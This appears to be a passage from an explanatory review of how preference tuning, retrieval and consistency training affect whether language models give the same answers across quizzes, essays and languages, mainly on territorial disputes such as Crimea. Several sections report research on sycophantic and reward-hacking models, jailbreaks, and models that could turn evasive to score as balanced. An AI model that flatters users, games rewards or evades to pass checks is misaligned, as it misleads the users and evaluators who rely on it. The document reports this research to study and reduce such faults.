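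The experiment also does not measure a cross-mode gap in the strict sense, because both measures are based on adjectives. One prompt names a group and the other quotes someone's writing. The experiment shows that training can affect answers to some prompts more than others, even when the answers take a similar form.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed no bias on three existing benchmarks that test for it directly, but did show bias in word associations. In the word association test, a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. The score is the share of positive words assigned to the socially favoured group, plus the share of negative words assigned to the other group, minus 1, so random assignment averages 0. For example, a hypothetical model that assigns four of five positive words to the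 favoured group and three of five negative words to the other scores 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medicine in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, testing ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and six sizes of Qwen 3. The average score was 0.38. When ChatGPT-4o had to assign words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to white or Black patients, it scored 0.997, close to the maximum.

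They also had the models write short profiles of two people and choose between them, for example which patient was more likely to follow medical advice. About 66 per cent of these choices followed the stereotype, which is 0.33 on the same scale. The difference between associations and choices varied greatly by subject. For socioeconomic status, the score fell from 0.56 in associations to 0.12 in choices, while for religion it rose from 0.18 to 0.40. The rise for religion would be hard to explain if tuning simply hid a bias in choices and left it in associations.

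Jia and colleagues found that stronger associations went with fewer discriminatory choices (the odds ratios are below 1), although they report the opposite in their summary. They acknowledge the inverse relationship later in the paper and suggest that obvious bias may trigger safety training. They also conclude that current safety training fails to remove hidden bias. The finished models do have hidden bias, but they were not tested before tuning, so the associations could have been stronger, weaker or the same beforehand.

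Some evidence suggests that tuning affects more than direct answers. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced text that favoured the in-group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models did. These completions are free text, though very short, so tuning may well affect free text too. The extent of the effect probably depends on what the training examples and the raters covered.

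### Models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian

Political differences can also appear after developers adapt a model for a particular language. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and three models built from it (Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian). They asked each model, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, to discuss two opposing positions on each of ten disputes about Ukraine and to give the percentage probability that the position contradicting the Russian narrative was right. Some prompts asked for a detailed analysis and others for a quick, conversational answer.

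In the Russian-language analyses, Lapa gave the position opposing Russian narratives an average probability of only 50.5 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for Gemma, 77.5 for MamayLM and 78 for Saiga. Lapa and MamayLM, both intended for Ukrainian, had moved in opposite directions from Gemma, so a model's intended users were a poor predictor of its answers.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's additional training text may have contained little political argument, especially in Russian, but they did not examine it. Adaptation can mean further training on ordinary documents, training on example responses, preference tuning or a mixture. The results therefore show that further training can change a model's answers in unexpected ways, but not what effect preference tuning has.

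The most relevant results for consistency are single responses in which the text and the number did not match. In a Russian-language analysis of whether Ukrainians and Russians are distinct nations, Gemma listed seven arguments that they are distinct and six that they are one people. It concluded that the evidence for distinct nations was significantly stronger, then gave that position a probability of 35 per cent. In the conversational version, it gave 75 per cent.

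On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa and Saiga listed much the same facts in Russian, but Lapa gave the opposing position a probability of 30 per cent and Saiga gave it 95 per cent. Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical counterarguments. The adaptation may have changed how the models weighed the facts more than which facts they mentioned. However, Kamińska and Klynina chose this case for its extreme scores and did not code each text's stance separately from its probability. If they coded stance this way for Gemma and the three adapted models, they could measure whether adaptation had changed the stance or the probability more.

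On the annexation of Crimea, all four models gave exactly 75 per cent in the Russian-language analysis, and two of them produced identical texts. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of international legal material about Crimea. That could be right, but the four models also share a starting point, and adaptation may not have changed this answer.

### Other explanations for the same gap

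A researcher who finds a 30-point gap in a tuned model should consider several other causes before blaming uneven tuning. The invented example above, in which closed answers rose from 70 to 95 per cent and articles from 60 to 65, helps distinguish them.

A base model can favor different countries in the two modes before any tuning, because legal documents about Crimea and hotel addresses in Simferopol may mention different countries. The formula multiplies the starting odds, so equal tuning in both modes would preserve the original difference in log-odds. In the example, that difference grows from 0.4 to 2.3. The frequency of names in the training text could explain the initial 0.4, but not the increase. It would be the better explanation if the difference had been 2.3 from the start.

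The two prompts may differ in meaning, with the closed question concerning legal status and the article describing actual control. Tuning could widen the gap between the answers by making the model better at distinguishing the two, which would be an improvement. The researcher can repeat the test with an article prompt that specifies legal sovereignty. If the articles then shift as much as the closed answers, the prompts caused the earlier gap. If the articles still hardly change, uneven tuning becomes more likely.

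**Format skill.** A base model may fail to treat the question as a choice between options. Suppose it picks at random in 56 per cent of runs and names Ukraine 95 per cent of the time in the rest. Its total will be 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.95, or about 70 per cent. Training it to choose between the options as asked would raise that to 95 per cent without changing its position on Crimea. A similar rise on an uncontested question, such as which country Sicily belongs to, would point to format skill. If the base model already answers questions about Sicily correctly in the same format, this explanation is much less convincing.

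**Sampling noise.** With 100 runs for each of the four measurements, the difference between the two log-odds shifts is 1.9, plus or minus about 1.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The shift for the articles is 0.2, plus or minus about 0.6, so the researcher can't tell whether tuning changed them at all. More runs would narrow both ranges. To measure how much the result depends on chance events during training, such as the order of the examples, the researcher would instead have to tune the same starting model several times.

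**Evasion.** Tuning can make a model more cautious in articles, which can look like a failure to change its position. Suppose that before tuning, 60 of 100 articles implied that Crimea was Ukrainian and 40 that it was Russian. After tuning, 65 imply that it is Ukrainian, 5 that it is Russian, and 30 leave the question open. The Ukrainian share of all articles has risen by only 5 points, but among articles that take a position it has risen from 60 to 93 per cent. That is a shift of about 2.2 in log-odds, almost the same as in closed answers. Reporting evasions separately would distinguish this caution from uneven tuning, which would leave many articles still implying Russian sovereignty.

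**System prompts.** Companies and developers often add instructions that the user doesn't see. If an instruction to stay neutral on disputed borders applies only when the model writes articles, it could produce a gap between modes without any difference in tuning. The researcher can run the same model in both modes with no system prompt, as Kamińska and Klynina did, and then with the same system prompt in both. If the gap disappears when the instruction is removed, it is not evidence of uneven tuning, although tuning may have taught the model to follow such instructions.

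These checks narrow down the causes, but an experiment on the training itself would provide stronger evidence. A researcher could tune one copy of an open model on closed answers about Crimea and another on articles, then test both copies in both modes. If each copy changed mainly in the mode it was trained on, that would be direct evidence that the effect does not carry over evenly. Wang and colleagues did half of this when they trained models on written safety replies and tested them in multiple choice. For the result to apply to preference tuning, the new experiment would have to train on comparisons between responses instead of example answers to imitate.

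### What outsiders cannot infer about closed models

People outside a company can usually test its finished model but not the earlier versions, so they cannot tell whether preference tuning created a cross-mode gap, left it unchanged or reduced a larger one. They can still measure the gap, compare it with the gap on uncontested questions, and check whether rewording the prompts removes it.

Comparing two releases of a chatbot does not solve this, because the newer model may differ in its training documents, size and example responses as well as its preference data. Even Hofmann and colleagues, who could test both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, could not be certain that human feedback was the only relevant change.

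Outsiders also can't tell from the outputs alone what the raters rewarded. In the formula, a model may name Ukraine 95 per cent of the time because the starting model already did so or because the reward strongly favoured that answer. If the share of closed answers naming Ukraine rose from 70 to 95 per cent, d/β must have been about 2.1, but a large d with a large β gives the same ratio as a small d with a small β. Asking the model about its training doesn't help much, since its explanation is also generated text and may be wrong.

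Results from open models can show that uneven tuning is possible, but a closed model may have been trained differently. The company that made it could run the same closed questions and article prompts, without a system prompt, on versions saved before and after each training stage. Publishing the results would let outsiders see at which stage the gap changed, even if the models and preference data stayed private.

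## Can models be made more consistent, and when should they be?

The usual preference-tuning objective scores each response against its own prompt, so it doesn't require a model's essay to agree with its quiz answer. Developers can add that requirement to training, supply documents for the model to draw on, or write rules for how it should present disputes. These methods can all increase agreement without making the answers more accurate. Some disagreements between outputs are also correct, and removing them would make a model worse.

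### Training a model on its own agreeing answers

Li and colleagues, who tested whether models accept their own answers, also proposed a way to make them do so more often. Their method, *consistency fine-tuning*, does not need people to supply correct answers:

1. The model answers a set of questions as a generator.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model judges each answer as a validator.
3. The researchers discard every pair in which the answer and the judgement disagree.
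4. They train the model to make both parts of the remaining pairs more likely.
5. The trained model produces a new set of pairs, and the process repeats.

Step 4 maximises log p(answer | question) + log p(judgement | validation prompt), averaged over the remaining pairs. Each round restarts training from the original model but uses pairs from the most recently trained model.

In 2023, this raised the average consistency of Alpaca 30B on six tasks from 65.1 per cent to 85.9 after one round, 93.0 after two and 94.1 after three. Training on all the pairs, unfiltered, left it at 63.4 per cent, so the gain came from the filter. Consistency also rose outside the training set, from 71.4 to 86.1 per cent on a different collection of factual questions and from 65.9 to 87.1 per cent on new writing styles. These tests still paired an answer with a judgement of it, so they don't show whether the gains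 would extend to articles.

Accuracy mostly improved too, but on two arithmetic tasks it later fell while consistency kept rising:

| Task and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction: consistency | 62.9% | 82.6% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Addition and subtraction: correct judgements | 74.3% | 86.9% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Changing one number to reach a target: consistency | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
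| Changing one number to reach a target: correct answers | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |

Li and colleagues write that later rounds kept performance at the same level. This is roughly true except on the last task, where the third round eliminated most of the gain in correct answers.

### How a model becomes consistently wrong

The filter keeps a pair whenever its two parts agree, even if both contain the same error. In an invented example, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 70 of 100 answers and Canberra in 30. When the same model validates these answers, it accepts Sydney 90 per cent of the time and Canberra 60 per cent. The filter therefore keeps 63 answers that name Sydney and 18 that name Canberra. If the trained model reproduces those proportions, it will name Sydney 78 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after a second round with the same validator. Each round multiplies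 the odds of the wrong answer by 90/60, or 1.5. If the validator accepted Canberra more often than Sydney, the same process would correct the error.

Consistency fine-tuning is therefore riskier for a weaker model. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's consistency on harmful questions from 58.1 to 71.2 per cent, but the model's judgements were correct less often than after training on unfiltered pairs (85.1 against 89.9 per cent). Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the agreeing pairs were wrong.

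A researcher could adapt the method to quizzes and articles. In the earlier invented example, 95 per cent of closed answers name Ukraine, and 65 per cent of the articles that take a position imply the same. If the researcher pairs answers with these articles at random, both indicate Ukraine in 0.95 × 0.65 = 61.75 per cent of pairs and Russia in 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75 per cent. Ukraine therefore accounts for 97 per cent of the agreeing pairs, and training on them should bring the articles closer to the closed answers. But if the two countries' shares were reversed, the filter would favour Russia just as strongly. The researcher would also have to discard evasive articles, because the model could otherwise learn to avoid contradictions by never stating which country Crimea is in.

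### Newer training methods

A model's most likely answers can agree with its judgements even if the rest of its ranking does not. Gemma 2 2B, for example, preferred "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals. But it was less likely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal" than to produce the matching word in other cases where it strongly preferred "Yes". *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures consistency over a set of candidate answers, using the correlation between the generator's log-odds for each answer and the validator's log-odds of saying "Yes" to it.

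To raise that correlation, RankAlign takes two question-and-answer pairs and trains the validator to rank them in the same order as the generator, which assigns a higher probability to one answer than the other. If u is the log-probability of "Yes" for the pair that should rank higher and v for the other, the loss is −log σ(u − v), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 when u exceeds v by 2, and about 2.13 when v exceeds u by 2. Unlike direct preference optimization, which compares two responses to one prompt, RankAlign links outputs across prompts by comparing the same response, "Yes", to two prompts.

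The correlation rose by an average of 0.318 across the models and tasks. The results for Gemma 2 2B on two tasks show the drawbacks this increase can have. Accuracy here is the share of candidate answers that the generator classifies correctly, by ranking correct answers among its 100 most likely tokens and incorrect ones outside them.

| Training | Categories: correlation | Categories: accuracy | Synonyms: correlation | Synonyms: accuracy |
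|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 83.7% | 0.584 | 77.7% |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 0.730 | 49.7% | 0.550 | 77.7% |
| RankAlign | 0.942 | 83.8% | 0.766 | 51.1% |
| RankAlign with the generator following the validator | 0.871 | 90.2% | 0.471 | 79.3% |

RankAlign made the generator and validator more consistent with each other on synonyms, but the generator became much less accurate. Consistency fine-tuning did poorly on both tasks, although Rodriguez and colleagues had to change its filter to suit their data and tested it on Gemma 2 2B, which is far smaller than Alpaca 30B.

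*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats the validator's judgements as the model's beliefs. Under its definition, a model is consistent if it can generate every response that it accepts as valid and no others, even if its beliefs are false. This allows for questions with many correct answers. A model that accepts "Lviv" as a Ukrainian city may seldom give that answer when asked to name one, because Kyiv and Odesa are also correct. The definition also assumes that every response is clearly valid or invalid, which is more realistic for naming cities than for writing essays on disputed law.

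Other methods train a model to give the same output when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied this to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Training on the model's outputs defended better against jailbreaks than training on its internal activations did. The activation training had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

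Consistency training can also strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The sycophantic models had learned from conversations in which the user's arithmetic was always right. The researchers then gave them wrong claims, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs. Results were better for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and two methods reduced it in 80 per cent of runs. These percentages do not measure how large the changes were.

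One of the seven methods comes close to training across generation modes. It has the model answer in a standard format, with written reasoning and as structured data, and keeps the sample if the standard answer agrees with at least one of the others. This method, too, increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. The filter keeps sycophantic answers when the model agrees with the user in all three formats.

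Africa and Mani also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate answers strengthens a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic and that these always score highest. The highest-scoring of three answers will then be sycophantic in 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, of cases. However, agreement does not explain all of their results, because training on the models' own answers without any selection produced much of the improvement in the less stable faults, such as reward hacking.

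### Supplying documents

Developers can also change answers without training the model. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tried this with the BorderLines questions, adding ten Wikipedia passages to each.

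Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o mini's answers on Crimea favoured Russia. With them, its answers consistently favoured Ukraine, as did most of the passages. The passages could therefore reverse the model's answer, but this did not necessarily correct an error, since "territory of" can refer to control as well as law.

Agreement between languages depended on which passages the software supplied. Passages in the language of the question raised Command-R's agreement from 64.2 to 74.3 per cent, but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 78.6 to 71.7 and GPT-4o's from 79.9 to 77.2. Passages in all the relevant languages raised Command-R's agreement to 78.7 per cent. English passages alone gave the highest overall agreement, probably because the models then used the same articles whatever the language of the question. But users would lose any information found only in the other languages' articles. The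 models usually favoured the country whose language the user spoke, but this bias reversed when the researchers supplied passages in a different language from the question.

A model can still give different answers when it receives the same passage. For questions about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the software retrieved the same neutral English passage in several languages. GPT-4o used the passage to support Vietnam's claim when asked in Vietnamese and China's when asked in simplified Chinese. Its answer to the English question also changed from Vietnam to China when the prompt asked for an explanation with citations instead of only a choice.

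Retrieval could even widen a gap between quiz answers and articles. A search for Crimea's legal status might find the General Assembly's resolution, while a search for hotels in Simferopol might find pages with Russian addresses. To prevent this, a developer could supply the same passage on the territory's status in both cases. The passage wouldn't change the borders on a generated map if they come from a separate file.

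### Rewards built from written principles

Developers who want to reward a particular way of handling disputes can write it down. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 behaviours that a judge model can score separately, such as overstating certainty. They used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward for a response is a weighted sum of its scores:

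reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

The model being trained ranked several responses to each prompt according to the constitution, and the researchers chose the reward weights that best predicted those rankings. They could then change one weight, select the response to each prompt that scored highest under the new reward, and train the model on those responses.

This revealed unintended incentives. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weights fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings rewarded it. Replacing that reward with a penalty made trained models less likely to rate a text higher just because the user said they liked it.

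Gaebler and colleagues used 2,000 generated questions on 25 American political topics, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. Each question asked for the model's view, for example on stricter gun control. A judge model scored each response from −3 to 3 by whether liberal or conservative Americans would view it more favourably. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three tested models to the right, including on seven topics kept out of training, such as abortion and guns.

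They therefore tested transfer to new topics but not to other generation modes. A model whose stated views had moved to the right might still write the same news summary as before. The judge also scored both unclear and politically neutral responses as zero, so a model that had become more evasive could look more balanced.

The method could reward agreement between modes more directly. To score sycophancy, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, requests a new response, and checks whether the model's assessment changes. Similarly, after a model writes an article about Crimea, the judge could ask it the closed question and penalise the article if it implied a different answer. Accuracy would need a separate reward, since a model could avoid the penalty by making its direct answer wrong as well.

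### What developers test for

OpenAI and Anthropic both evaluate political bias in free text, but their measures do not compare a model's positions across generation modes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. About a fifth of the prompts asked for opinions or interpretations, according to *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*, and OpenAI graded responses for faults such as belittling the user's view. OpenAI's summary, which the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, describes the models as close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. This compares responses to different wordings, so a model could do well on OpenAI's evaluation and still take one side in a quiz and the other in an essay, provided that each response sounded fair.

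Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025. Its test uses pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, then that it weakens it. The test checks whether both replies are equally detailed and engaged. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) says it also looks at refusals and at engagement with opposing perspectives. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* still describes prompts that cover several kinds of task, but each pair keeps the same task and varies the side taken.

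*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic used Claude as the main grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as a second grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. The score therefore depends partly on how the grader treats evasive responses.

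To do well on the healthcare pair, a model has to write two essays that contradict each other. The contradiction is acceptable because the user asked for each side's case, but it shows that even-handedness and consistency are different goals.

### Prescribed ways of presenting a dispute

A developer may also decide in advance how a model should present a territorial dispute. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the companies Cerebras and Inception. The paper includes the instructions the developers used to generate training examples about sovereignty. Under these instructions, responses should be balanced, fairly represent "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims" and promote peaceful solutions. A model that cannot do this safely and accurately must refuse.

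The rules for scoring the model are less balanced. Responses on regional issues are scored on whether they "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights and historical claims". Suppose Valdoria and Kestran both claim an island. A model that followed this rule would affirm Valdoria's claim when asked about Valdoria and Kestran's when asked about Kestran.

The published system prompt is a third approach. Its Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political subjects, with short, general answers that mention no parties or viewpoints. The English version does not, so the instructions could make answers differ between languages. With the system prompt, the larger model's share of safe responses rose from 88.7 to 99.1 per cent on questions written from a government's perspective. But the judge's first question allows either a refusal or an unbiased answer, so some of the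 increase may come from evasion.

Publishing the instructions helps even people who disagree with them. If the instructions were unpublished, an outsider who found a vague answer about a border could not tell whether the developers had intended it.

### When should answers differ?

Outputs should differ when the user has asked for different things. A map of who governs Crimea and a map of its internationally recognised borders should colour the peninsula differently. A novel may describe a future in which every state recognises Crimea as Russian, and a debate speech may argue for recognition, even if the same model names Ukraine as the legal sovereign, because in both cases the user has asked for something other than the model's own answer. The speech still shouldn't include false evidence, such as an invented UN vote, which would mislead its audience whichever side it argued for.

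Legal uncertainty can also justify a difference between a model's essay and its forced-choice answer. When treaties leave a question open and the essay explains this, training the model to make its essay match a forced "yes" would remove the more accurate output. It would be better to add "the law is unsettled" to the permitted answers.

A model's text should not presuppose something that contradicts the model's answer to a direct question, unless the text or the request marks the difference. Suppose a user asks for a factual school handout, and the model writes "Tourism grew after the UN recognised Crimea's referendum" (an invented example). If the same model correctly answers a direct question by saying that the General Assembly declared the referendum invalid, the handout is wrong. A pupil is unlikely to check the claim about the UN because the sentence is mainly about tourism. Tone and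 length can still vary. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly says that ChatGPT's personal settings change how it communicates facts but not the facts themselves.

### Neutrality or settled law?

A developer that wants two outputs to agree still has to choose the answer they should give. One option is to stay neutral on every dispute in every mode. People on both sides use the same chatbots, and a company has no obvious authority to settle their disagreements. Neutrality may also increase trust. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics. Prompts could make many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. A neutral rule is also easy to apply to short labels, for example by writing "Simferopol, Crimea" without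 a country.

But a neutral answer can leave out what the user needs to know. Someone who asks whether an army may recruit children under 15 should learn that the Rome Statute makes it a war crime, not that opinions differ. Presenting a widely rejected legal claim as equal to a widely accepted one also misdescribes the dispute. If the model states the law plainly, the user can check the statement, and the model can apply it to essays and maps as well as direct questions.

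It is hard to decide what counts as settled. Even on Crimea, the General Assembly's resolution was not binding, and Russia rejects its conclusion. A developer that calls its own reading "settled law" could present a political choice as a fact.

The two approaches conflict less if the model names the source of a legal claim. It can state that Russia governs Crimea, that the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and that Russia disputes this, while staying neutral on what a peace agreement should say. Those statements don't depend on the user's politics, so there is no reason to change them between a quiz and an article. Where states disagree about the law and no court or international body has addressed the question, the model should describe the disagreement in both formats. A hotel address has no room for this, so it is better to leave out the country unless the user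 needs a particular postal format.
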